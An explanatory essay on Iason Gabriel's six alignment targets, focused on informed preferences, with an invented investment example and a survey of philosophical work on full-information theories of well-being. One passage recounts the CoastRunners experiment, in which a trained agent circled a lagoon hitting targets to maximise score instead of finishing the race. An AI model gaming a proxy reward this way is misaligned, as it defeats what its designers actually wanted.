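# Informed preferences as an alignment target in Iason Gabriel's "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment"

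## What are the six things Gabriel says an AI could be aligned with?

Value alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human values. It requires an alignment target, which is what a system's behaviour should match, such as a person's orders, their preferences, or what is good for them. One such target is informed preferences, which are what a person would want if they were rational and informed. These may differ from what the person actually asks for or chooses.

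Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at the AI company DeepMind, discussed informed preferences as the fourth of six possible targets in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. The paper came out as a preprint in January 2020 and in the journal *Minds and Machines* that October. Gabriel taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford and worked for the United Nations before joining DeepMind, where he now leads a research team on ethics and alignment, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still gives the same six targets in the same order.

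### The technical and the normative problem

Gabriel splits alignment into two parts. The technical part is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them. The normative part is which values or principles to build in. His paper is about the normative part, but he doubts that engineers can solve the technical part first and then load in whatever values they like, a view he calls the "simple thesis". The choice of technical method may already favour some values over others. For example, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, has the same structure as utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Rights fit this method less well, because they forbid doing certain things to a person however large the gain elsewhere.

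Gabriel argues that having a system learn values by watching people still leaves a moral choice about the data. Inverse reinforcement learning works roughly this way: the system observes behaviour and infers what reward the behaviour would maximise. Someone must still decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and whether to include people who are plainly unethical. Gabriel's argument rests on the distinction between facts and values, often credited to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. No amount of information about what people do or believe settles what anyone ought to do, since people can be wrong. In the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), a podcast interview, Gabriel illustrates this with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare.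 Nearly everyone wanted fewer deaths, but in many parts of the world, he says, people also ranked the lives of the rich above those of the poor. A system that learned from their answers would learn that ranking too.

Someone could accept the distinction between facts and values and still hold that an AI ought simply to obey its user. They would then have to defend obedience as a moral premise, but the distinction doesn't show that their defence must fail. Gabriel therefore has to argue against the targets separately, and he spends much of the middle of his paper doing so.

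### The six targets

People who write about alignment have used several words for the target as if they were interchangeable. Gabriel quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 wanted machines to have the purpose that "we really desire", then the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which speak of "human values", and then a 2018 paper by the AI researcher Jan Leike and colleagues about the user's "intentions". A person can desire one thing, intend another and value a third. Gabriel therefore distinguishes:

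1. Instructions: the system does what its principal (the person on whose behalf it acts) tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what the principal means it to do.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what the principal's behaviour shows that they prefer.
4. Informed preferences: it does what the principal would want if they were rational and informed. Gabriel also calls these ideal preferences.
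5. Interests, or well-being: it does what is objectively best for the principal.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society".

"Rational" in the fourth definition means instrumentally rational, or good at choosing means to whatever ends one has. "Objectively" in the fifth means that the answer does not depend only on what the person wants or feels. Gabriel's examples of objective goods include health, security, shelter, education and social relationships.

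This part of the paper mainly concerns one person and one AI agent. That keeps the definitions simple but postpones the question of what a system should do when several people want different things from it. The sixth definition doesn't fit this limit well, because it mentions society. Technical researchers had mostly made the same simplification. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe that alignment work has concentrated on a single human operator, and they name three answers that were prominent among AI researchers at the time: instructions, intentions and preferences. They do not list informed preferences separately. Nor did Gabriel in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the short summary that DeepMind posted in January 2020 under nearly the same title as the paper. There he goes straight from revealed preferences to interests and values.

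### Why not instructions or intentions?

An AI that follows instructions can take them too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish, but it wasn't what he wanted. Gabriel's modern example is an experiment with the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they trained a system to maximise the score. The system learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

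The researchers gave the boat a score rather than an instruction in words. The score was a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what they wanted. Gabriel's point applies to both instructions and scores. It is very hard to write down a broad objective that captures everything people care about, so a system will probably optimise for a proxy.

The second target is attractive because a system that grasped what people mean would avoid Midas's kind of trouble. It is also difficult to meet, because much of what an instruction conveys goes unspoken. To fill in the rest, a system may need a model of the culture, institutions and practices that let people understand one another. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on this, but that success would not be enough.

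Intentions are incomplete. Gabriel borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that intentions belong to partial plans, which people fill in as they go. A system that works much faster than any human will run into choices that the plan doesn't cover, with nobody available to ask, and it will need some other basis for deciding. A system also can't carry out an intention like "do what is best for everyone" without some view of what is best.

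Intentions can also rest on false beliefs or poor reasoning, and people can intend to harm themselves or others. Gabriel says in the Future of Life Institute interview that we can't judge the quality of an intention from an AI's ability to follow it.

These two complaints call for different remedies. If intentions are incomplete, a designer can keep them as the target and add something to cover the gaps, or have a human always available to give directions. Gabriel grants that there would always be such a human on one vision of AI, in which the system works as a tool. If the intention is bad, the system may have to go against what its principal clearly means. Giving the principal the facts might correct an intention based on a mistake, but not a malicious one. Gabriel would still let people direct AI through their intentions much of the time, and denies only that intentions should always decide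 what it does.

Gabriel still held this view in 2025. *A Matter of Principle?*, which he wrote with Geoff Keeling of Google, argues that alignment with human intentions gives too little guidance to systems that deal with many parties in many domains, and that the usual justification for it is of the wrong kind. In the 2020 paper, Gabriel also faults the next three targets: revealed preferences because people choose things that harm themselves or others, informed preferences because people may still want such things when better informed, and interests because what benefits a person may still be wrong.

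### An example

The following example is invented and does not come from Gabriel. A saver has £20,000 and tells an AI assistant to put all of it into a fund that a friend praised. The fund is equally likely to turn her money into £32,000 or £8,000 by the end of the year, but she doesn't know the odds. She needs £18,000 in a year for a house deposit. Her past trades show that she likes taking risks. The fund makes its profits by defrauding other people. Suppose the assistant knows all this, and that money outside the fund is safe and earns nothing.

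The average of £32,000 and £8,000 is £20,000, exactly what she has already. The fund offers her risk and no expected gain.

An assistant aligned with her instructions buys £20,000 of the fund. The odds, the house and the fraud make no difference, because she didn't mention them in her order.

An assistant aligned with her intentions buys it too, since she means what she says. It does better than a literal assistant only where she left something open. If the fund sold two kinds of share, one of which locked her money up for five years, a literal assistant might buy either, while this one would pick the kind she can sell in time for the house. The investment also puts her intention to buy a house at risk, but she doesn't know how great the risk is, and an assistant that corrected for her ignorance would be aligned with the fourth target instead.

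An assistant aligned with her revealed preferences relies on her trading history, which shows a taste for risk. The fund and cash have the same average outcome, so someone neutral about risk would be indifferent between them, while someone who likes risk would prefer the fund. The assistant therefore buys the fund, and might have done so even without being asked.

Informed preferences are the first target for which the odds and the deposit clearly matter. If she puts everything in, she has an even chance of ending the year £10,000 short of the deposit. If the house matters most to her, then knowing the odds and reasoning well, she would not want the assistant to carry out her order. She might still want a small gamble. The fund returns 40 percent of her stake at worst, so she could put in about £3,300 and be sure of keeping the £18,000 she needs. The assistant buys that much or nothing, depending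 on how much she would enjoy the bet. If she knew the same odds and would still prefer an even chance of £32,000 to the certainty of a house, the assistant puts everything in. Once informed, she would also know about the fraud, and whether she still wanted to invest would depend on whether she minded it.

An assistant aligned with her interests keeps all £20,000 out of the fund, even if she would knowingly choose to bet it. On any ordinary view of what is good for her, a secure home matters more than the excitement of a bet with no expected profit. The fraud is not itself a reason to stay out here, because its victims are other people. If the fund had offered a sure £32,000, her financial interest would have favoured buying.

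An assistant aligned with values refuses to buy any of the fund, whatever the odds, because the profits come from fraud. What it does with the money instead depends on which values it has. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant that followed Mill would turn down this fund but, if she insisted, put her whole deposit into an honest fund with the same odds. Alignment with values can therefore leave her freer to risk her own money than alignment with her interests. If the values were hers alone, and she saw nothing wrong with fraud, Gabriel's definition would give the assistant no reason to refuse.

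### Gabriel's conclusion

Gabriel concludes that AI should be aligned with principles that people can accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, rather than with a single true moral theory. Reasonable people disagree about morality, which the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everybody, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on the rest. Gabriel suggests three ways of looking for fair principles. One is an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons; human rights are his most promising candidate. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. He expects that they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want it to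 be open to human control and to benefit the worst off. The third is for people to debate and vote on the principles, which he thinks is more promising than adding up everyone's preferences by formula. He says the three can be combined. Under the resulting principles, people would still direct their own AI systems, within limits that others could also accept.

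## Why does Gabriel consider informed preferences, and why does he move past them?

Gabriel spends only a few paragraphs on informed preferences, between a criticism of revealed preferences and a longer discussion of interests. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. A person's behaviour is a poor guide to what an AI should do for them. It is hard to tell which preferences lie behind it, and those preferences may harm the person, harm others, or have shrunk to fit a deprived life.
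2. Some of these faults come from missing information or bad reasoning. An AI that did what people would want if they were informed and instrumentally rational would avoid those faults, and might come closer to what people really want.
3. However, designers would have to correct the preferences they observe, so the method would no longer be strictly empirical.
4. A person can be fully informed and instrumentally rational and still want to harm themselves or others.
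5. An AI aligned with informed preferences may therefore still need limits on what it does.
6. A stronger notion of rationality, on which some ends are themselves irrational, would exclude the bad ends. But philosophers disagree about whether rationality applies to ends at all, and about which ends it would exclude.
7. It may therefore be better to choose a target that people disagree about less, such as a person's interests.

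### The case against revealed preferences

Revealed preferences have some advantages. An assistant that learns from behaviour can act in real time when nobody is there to instruct it, and it uses data that is available. It can also learn what other people would hate for it to do.

The first problem is that preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, because any behaviour is optimal under many reward functions. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good. Gabriel adds that it may be impossible to choose among these functions without controversial assumptions about how rational people are. Someone who keeps losing at chess could be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose, and an observer can't tell which from the moves alone. Behaviour also gives evidence only about choices people have actually faced, so it reveals little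 about emergencies, where a mistake could matter most.

Gabriel sees no clear reason why a system should follow people's preferences, even if it inferred them perfectly. He allows that satisfying them may be a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy. But people choose things that harm them, because they don't know the effects, are addicted, discount the future steeply or want to hurt themselves. They have preferences about how others live, including other people's sexuality, and some want others to suffer. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that a person with a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone luckier.

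Supporters of preference-based alignment already know about many of these problems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the approach, acknowledges that supporters have themselves raised the problems of antisocial preferences, changing preferences and the difficulty of inferring preferences. The natural next step for them is to correct the flaws in people's preferences.

### What would informing people fix?

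Aligning an AI with informed preferences corrects for ignorance by definition. Someone who wants a medicine without knowing that it reacts badly with another she takes would stop wanting it once she knew, so an assistant aligned with her informed preferences wouldn't order it. This is probably a large gain, since many bad choices are simple mistakes.

Steep discounting is a harder case for informed preferences. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person values a reward of size *A* after a delay of *D* days at *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.2, she values £110 in 31 days at about £15.30 now and £100 in 30 days at about £14.30, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, she can have the £100 immediately and values £110 tomorrow at only about £91.70, so she takes the £100. She had all the facts on both days. Instrumental rationality corrects her only if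 it includes keeping to a plan, and then someone has to decide which of her two rankings is her real one. A person who always cares little about her future never changes her mind, so she has no inconsistency to correct.

Idealizing preferences similarly corrects some cases of addiction but not others. A smoker who wants above all to quit is not doing what her own goal requires, and a rational version of her would want help, but one who knows the risks and would still rather smoke has made no error of fact or reasoning. A wish to hurt oneself also remains after idealization, unless it rests on a false belief, such as the belief that an illness has no treatment.

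Whether better information corrects a preference about other people depends on the reason for the preference. A man may want the law to forbid his neighbours' relationship because he thinks it endangers children, and he may give this up when he learns that it doesn't. If he simply finds the relationship disgusting, the facts won't change his mind. Information can even make a malicious preference more harmful. A man who wants to ruin a rival, and wrongly thinks a rumour will do it, would want his assistant to try something more effective if he were better informed.

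Adaptive preferences raise a question about what "informed" means. Gabriel describes deprived people as mistakenly believing that they are entitled to hope for no more than they have. A mother who doesn't know that the local school takes girls is mistaken about what is possible. Information corrects her belief, though her hopes may take longer to recover. If she thinks that girls have no right to go to school, her mistake is a moral one. Gabriel doesn't say whether an informed person knows the moral truths as well as the ordinary facts. If being informed covers only the ordinary facts, the mother's moral mistake remains, but if it covers moral truths too, then informed preferences, the fourth target, already contain much of the sixth, values.

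Informed preferences partly solve one of the two problems of evidence, that of rare situations. A person would want something in a fire even if nobody has ever seen her in one, but a designer still has to find out what. The other problem, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, remains and probably gets worse. Suppose a system has a record of the saver from the earlier example buying her fund once. She may like risk, think the fund is safe, or want to please the friend who praised it. Predicting her next purchase may not require distinguishing between these motives. Predicting what she would do if she learned the odds does, because the odds would put her off if she thought the fund was safe but might not if she likes risk.

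### The corrective filter

Gabriel describes informed preferences as "the subset of preferences" that a person would have if informed and rational. "Subset" is the wrong word if it means a subset of the preferences she has now, because his definition concerns what she would want in a situation she isn't in. The saver wants to put £20,000 into the fund. If she knew the odds, she might want to put in £3,300, but she doesn't have that preference now. The assistant can't find this preference by removing the mistaken ones from those she has, so it has to predict it.

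*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that methods which try to remove cognitive biases when learning a reward might count as attempts to recover Gabriel's informed preferences. Such a method needs a model of how people go wrong, so somebody has to decide whether a pattern like the saver's love of risk is an error or a taste. Another approach is to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should be better than ordinary human preferences, calls such questions a real but partial improvement, partly because people's existing beliefs can distort their answers.

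Gabriel objects that a method with a "corrective lens or filter" is no longer strictly empiricist. That's true, but it is a weak reason to prefer the other targets. He has already said that inferring revealed preferences may require controversial assumptions about rationality, so that method wasn't strictly empirical either. He calls the study of interests only "quasi-empiricist", since nobody can observe them directly. Some claims about informed preferences are also easy to test. We can find out whether the saver would still want the fund if she knew the odds by telling her the odds. But no experiment can settle whether her taste for risk is an error, so deciding that requires the value judgement that learning from behaviour was supposed to avoid.

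### Hume's objection

Gabriel's main objection, the fourth step, is that full information and instrumental rationality are compatible with any kind of end. He takes this from David Hume, by way of the philosopher Simon Blackburn. In a September 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Gabriel calls it Hume's conjecture and says that a fully informed and rational person could "still desire pretty much anything at the end of the day", including something hugely destructive.

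Suppose the saver now knows the odds and still wants to put everything in, and that her only choices are to invest all her money or none of it. Let ending up with £8,000 have a value of 0 to her, £32,000 a value of 1, and keeping her money and buying the house a value of *u*. Her chances are even, so the gamble has an average value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If *u* is 0.4, she should gamble, because expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, requires her to pick the option with the highest average value to her. The theory doesn't require her to value a house by any minimum amount. She also knows that the fund makes its money by fraud, and she doesn't mind. An assistant aligned with her informed preferences would therefore buy £20,000 of the fund.

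This result raises two objections, one stronger than the other. One is that the assistant helps her harm herself. A defender of informed preferences can reply that she knows what she is risking, that the money is hers, and that nobody has shown that a house is better for her than a chance of riches. To call the bet self-harm, Gabriel needs a standard of what is good for her that doesn't depend on what she would want when informed. There may be such a standard, but Hume's point doesn't provide one.

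The other complaint is that the assistant helps her profit from fraud. The defender can't give the same reply here, because the victims lose their money however well informed she is. Since her preferences won't stop the assistant, something else has to, and the defender can add a rule against harming others. Gabriel's conclusion leaves room for such a rule, since he says only that it may still be necessary to constrain what the AI is allowed to do.

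Hume's claim is also only that informed people can want terrible things, not that they often do, and most savers would probably rather have the house. Informed preferences might therefore be a good enough target for an assistant with one ordinary user. They are a riskier target for a system that is very powerful or has millions of users, some of whom will be malicious. Alignment researchers have a related worry about machines. Gabriel and Ghazavi compare Hume's view with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. Someone who accepts that thesis about AI could still think human nature makes people an exception, but would need to argue for it.

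### Can rationality rule out bad ends?

One reply to Hume is to adopt a substantive view of rationality, which Gabriel associates with Immanuel Kant, Derek Parfit and Sen. On such a view, a rational person must also have ends worth pursuing, so someone who devotes their life to counting blades of grass is irrational however efficiently they count.

Gabriel calls this conception "contested and indeterminate". It is contested because some philosophers deny that rationality applies to ends, and indeterminate because those who accept that it does can't agree on which ends are rational. He notes that Joseph Raz considers many different aims valid, while Kant and Michael Smith think rationality leads to universal ends that are much the same as the moral law. A designer who followed Kant would end up close to the sixth target, with an assistant that refuses the fraudulent fund. A designer who followed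 Raz would have to specify which aims are valid before the assistant could do anything.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gabriel connects this dispute to a deeper one about morality. People who believe in substantive rationality tend to be moral realists, who think there are moral facts. A thorough anti-realist, he says, can't tell a cruel person that they have a reason to stop, and can only ask whether a kinder world wouldn't be nice. Gabriel wants an approach to alignment that realists and anti-realists could both accept, and doubts that arguing over what rationality requires will produce one.

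This is a good reason not to build an AI on substantive rationality, but it is not an objection to informed preferences as Gabriel defined them, since his definition mentions only instrumental rationality. A designer who uses that definition doesn't need to settle the disagreement between Kant and Raz. In the interview, Gabriel doesn't distinguish the two kinds of rationality. He says that aligning AI with people's "ideal and rational preferences" leads to the question of what rationality really means. But a designer has to answer that question only if they rely on rationality, rather than a separate rule, to deal with bad ends.

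### Interests, and why they are not enough

Gabriel thinks interests attract less disagreement because most people accept that some things, such as health and security, are part of a good life. He points to the capability approach, developed by Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they can do and be. He says its measures have won some acceptance across cultures. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says there is "significantly less disagreement" about well-being as a matter of empirical fact, and calls it a good proximate goal for alignment.

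Gabriel cites no survey comparing the two disagreements, and people can agree on a list without agreeing on how much each item counts. His list includes both autonomy and security, which conflict in the saver's bet, and it doesn't determine whether an assistant may refuse her. In a chapter Gabriel co-wrote, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* calls well-being "notoriously difficult to formalise" and asks who should decide what goes on such a list. Interests may still be easier to agree on than substantive rationality. In the same interview, Gabriel says interests also do significantly better than ideal preferences, but his reason is again the dispute over what rationality requires. A designer who asks only for instrumental rationality can mostly avoid that dispute.

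He also credits interests with solving two problems that informed preferences leave open. An AI aligned with a person's interests would not help them harm themselves, and one that responded to interests "in a group setting" would be harder to use against others. The second advantage arises partly because Gabriel compares one person's informed preferences with many people's interests. The saver's own interests don't rule out a fraud that pays well, and many people's informed preferences would include those of the fraud's victims, who would object. If both targets covered one person, or both covered everyone, interests would have less of an advantage in preventing malicious use.

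Gabriel doesn't stop at interests either. Stealing may benefit a person who has no right to steal. Punishing an innocent scapegoat may be wrong even if it benefits a whole society by averting violence. An account of interests also doesn't settle how to trade one person's interests against another's, or whether animals and people not yet born count. He notes that future people can get some weight through the preferences or interests of people now alive who care about them, but that this probably fades for the distant future. The natural world may also matter for its own sake. He therefore turns to values, which can include all of these considerations.

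### How strong is his verdict?

Gabriel's criticism of informed preferences is quite mild. He says that further limits "may still be necessary" and that it "may be better" to look for a less disputed target. In his conclusion, he lists instructions, expressed intentions and revealed preferences as targets that are not enough by themselves, but leaves out informed preferences. His abstract includes ideal preferences among the elements that a principle-based approach combines. These lists may not matter much, since he probably didn't write them as a careful ranking. But his argument supports only the claim that informed preferences are insufficient alone, which he thinks is true of interests too.

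Gabriel returns to informed preferences when he discusses how to combine many people's views. He grants that informed desires might fix some of the faults of adding up ordinary preferences, but says other difficulties remain. One is that people's preferences are often inconsistent and change with how a choice is described. Full rationality should help with that, but not with the impossibility results of social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual judgements into collective ones. Suppose three people rank three policies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives a circular ranking even if all three people are perfectly informed.

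A footnote to this discussion cites coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that applies the idea of informed preferences to humanity as a whole. Under this proposal, AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had spent longer growing up together, so far as their wishes would then converge. Gabriel and Ghazavi, who discuss the proposal a little more, worry that people debating such proposals can overlook the social side of alignment, because AI systems should follow principles that the people affected widely endorse. They don't argue that people's wishes would fail to converge.

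Gabriel can't object to hypothetical choice as such, since he recommends Rawls's veil of ignorance, which is also hypothetical. The veil differs from informed preferences in that it removes information instead of adding it. But he doesn't think a hypothetical choice is always enough. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that when AI profoundly affects people's lives, it matters both whether they would consent to what it does and whether they "actually have consented".

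## Does the philosophy of well-being bear out his doubts?

Philosophers have debated informed preferences for more than a century, usually to work out what makes a life go well for the person living it, which is a different question from Gabriel's. On a full-information theory, a person's good is what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. Critics have found serious problems with this theory, but most are different from the ones Gabriel raises. If the theory is true, his move from informed preferences to interests changes less than he suggests.

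### From Sidgwick to Railton

The simplest desire theory holds that getting what you want is good for you. Heathwood (2014) describes an obvious problem for it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. He badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual solution is to count only what he would want if he knew, and vividly appreciated, all the non-evaluative facts. Facts about what is good for him are excluded because they would make the theory circular. This settles a question that Gabriel leaves open, which is whether being informed includes knowing what is good for you.

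In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of the idea, in which a person's good is what they would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. He did not finally accept this view. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the idea further back to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two things is the one preferred by people fully acquainted with both. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied the idea to whole lives. He held that a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry out each plan. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid confrontation with the facts.

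Peter Railton gave a more exact version in 1986. He imagines an actual person, A, and an idealized counterpart, A+, who has full factual information, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no lapses of instrumental rationality. Something is good for A if A+ "would want his nonidealized self A to want" it, as quoted in Metapsychology's review of Railton's collected essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*. Philosophers call A+ an ideal advisor.

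In Gabriel's version, the AI does "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed". This leaves open whether the AI serves my informed self or my actual self. Suppose the saver from the earlier example could pay £200 for an hour with an independent financial adviser. If she already knew everything about funds, she wouldn't need the hour or want her assistant to book it. But A+, thinking about what her uninformed self needs, might well want it booked. The philosopher James Griffin gives an opposite example, which Heathwood discusses. With an educated palate, Griffin might want caviar, but giving him caviar now would do him no favour. Gabriel probably means what his informed self would want for his actual self, and that is the better target.

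Railton's formula doesn't quite fit an AI either, because it concerns what A should want, while an assistant needs to know what to do. If A is an insomniac, A+ might want her to sleep but not want her to desire sleep, since trying hard to sleep keeps her awake. The assistant should presumably still dim the lights. A designer could combine the two versions by having the assistant do what A+ would want it to do for A.

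Even then, A+ might not want what is good for A. Heathwood points out that an ideal advisor could despise A's ignorance and bad taste, and wish him ill. Philosophers can't solve this by stipulating that A+ wants only what is good for A, because "good for A" is what they are trying to define. A designer who added the same condition would need a separate account of what is good for A, which is Gabriel's fifth target, interests.

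Gabriel draws little on this literature. He cites L. W. Sumner, Amartya Sen, Martha Nussbaum and Derek Parfit, but not Sidgwick, Brandt or Railton, nor the critics Connie Rosati, David Sobel and David Enoch. He cites *A Theory of Justice*, but doesn't mention its account of a person's good when he discusses informed preferences. He treats them as a correction to revealed preferences, and doesn't consider that they might define a person's interests.

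### Can one advisor compare every life?

A+ would have to know what every life open to A is like from the inside. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that this approach is unworkable. One of his examples, which he repeated in 2009, is a first kiss. To appreciate a possible first kiss fully, A+ has to experience it as someone who has never kissed anyone. Once she has tried one, she can't try the others in the same way. If she could forget each life before living the next, her verdicts from different occasions may still conflict, and it isn't obvious how to weigh them, as gwern points out in *Against Utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument on the forum LessWrong.

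Rosati raised a similar problem in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike trying licorice ice cream, living either life would change what you were able to appreciate. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that A must care what A+ wants. The advisor needs empathy to understand how a blunt person hurts her friends, but if the blunt person has none, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants.

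Norlin replies that Rosati makes such an advisor hard to imagine but doesn't show that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about their options. If being informed meant knowing all that the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the result.

Another reply, from a commenter on gwern's summary, is that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others would recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. A good definition of baldness doesn't settle whether some people are bald, and a good theory of well-being might not rank some pairs of lives. This is reasonable as philosophy but less helpful to a designer, since an assistant has to do something even when two lives are incomparable. It could leave the decision to the person, which is probably what most people would want when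 choosing a career or deciding whether to have children.

Most of an assistant's work also demands much less. The saver needs only to know the odds and think about her house deposit, without experiencing every life she might lead. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are therefore a bigger problem for a theory that ranks whole lives than for an assistant that handles someone's savings. Gabriel's definition requires only that a person be "informed", although he speaks of "full information" when he gives Hume's objection.

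### Why idealize at all?

Enoch asked in a 2005 paper why someone who thinks that desires make things good should count only informed desires. His argument, which Sobel sets out, compares informing desires to replacing a watch's battery. We replace the battery because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, informing people's desires makes sense if better information helps them find an independent fact about their good. But if their desires create that fact, it is unclear what the information is for. The desire theorist can either go back to actual desires and accept that eating the cherry pie is good for Heathwood, or admit that something other than desire makes things good.

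Sobel answers that information makes a desire accurate about its object. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage she imagines and wants is different from the one she would get. Sobel compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate between flavours so that she tastes each one properly, but they needn't believe that she has a correct favourite apart from what she likes. Enoch disagreed in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

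Sobel's answer is convincing when people don't know what an option is like. It would justify telling the saver the odds but not making her less fond of risk, because a taste for risk isn't a false belief about the fund. His reason for idealizing therefore supports a fairly modest correction.

Heathwood avoids idealizing altogether by counting only actual desires, including later ones. Eating the pie satisfies one desire but frustrates many later ones, such as the desire not to feel sick, so it can be bad for the eater overall. An assistant built on this view would try to predict what its principal will actually want later. That may be easier than predicting what she would want in a situation that never happens.

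### The grass-counter

Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. It is hard to see why more information would change his aim. Rawls said we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic aversion to other people. But if the man really enjoys this and nothing else, and nobody can change that, Rawls accepted that counting grass is good for him. Heathwood calls this kind of reply biting the bullet. He notes that we can still criticise some strange desires on moral or aesthetic grounds, even if satisfying them is not bad for the person.

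Gabriel, citing a book of Warren Quinn's essays, uses the same example for the opposite purpose, to illustrate the substantive view of rationality that he then sets aside. His grass-counter also has more to lose, since he neglects his relationships, health and well-being, whereas Rawls's man enjoys nothing else. If A+ would want Gabriel's man to want friends and good health instead, he is making a mistake on a full-information theory too. If A+ would still want him to count grass, the counting does not harm his well-being on that theory.

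Someone who believes in objective goods will say that friendship would be better for the man even if he never cared about it. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we benefit a person by giving her things that will never interest her. Both positions have odd implications, but Heathwood's objection is stronger when the question is what an AI should do, because an assistant that kept taking the man away from his lawn to dinners he would never enjoy wouldn't seem to be helping him.

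### A recent defence

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes informed preferences from ideal preferences, a distinction that Gabriel's terminology blurs. Informed preferences are those that people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli defends the theory that satisfying informed preferences makes people better off and answers five objections to it. He rejects the version based on ideal preferences, which he considers untenable.

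Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden doubt that people contain an inner rational agent with consistent preferences. Fumagalli replies that the theory doesn't need one. It requires accurate information and some consistency, whatever psychological process produced the preferences. For example, if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must also prefer A to C. Other critics say that economists can't work out what anyone's informed preferences are. Fumagalli thinks they often can, at least within a range.

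The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises a deeper objection, that finding out what people would prefer is different from finding out what is good for them. Fumagalli answers that many cases are uncontroversial, and that rival theories have disputed cases too. This is probably his weakest answer, because it shows that the theory does no worse than its rivals in hard cases, but not that satisfying informed preferences is what makes a life go well.

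The remaining two objections concern the idea of a preference. Some critics object that economists use the word for both patterns of choice and mental attitudes, but Fumagalli thinks different meanings can suit different purposes. Others would replace preferences with something more basic, such as desires or brain measurements. He replies that desires can be just as vague and disputed, and that similar brain processes can lead to choices with very different effects on welfare.

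Fumagalli doesn't try to answer Rosati or Sobel's 1994 paper, because he thinks their arguments count only against ideal preferences. His more modest theory fits Gabriel's word "informed" well. But in his theory, how much information a person needs can vary with the person and the choice, so a designer would have to decide how much is enough.

Hausman and Michael McPherson think that if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it, their preferences are evidence of what is good for them, whatever makes it good. This would suit a designer persuaded by Enoch, because informed preferences could then indicate what is good for people as a reliable watch indicates the time. But the designer would be aiming at people's interests and using their preferences only as evidence. Fumagalli objects that without a theory of welfare it is hard to tell when this evidence is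 reliable.

### Malice and self-sacrifice

A full-information theory may imply that hurting someone would be good for a sadist who knows all the facts and still wants to do it. This is unpleasant, but even if something is good for him, it doesn't follow that anyone else should help him get it. Gabriel makes a similar point about interests with his example of stealing. Malicious preferences are a strong moral objection to an AI that satisfies every informed preference, but they don't clearly show that the theory of well-being is false.

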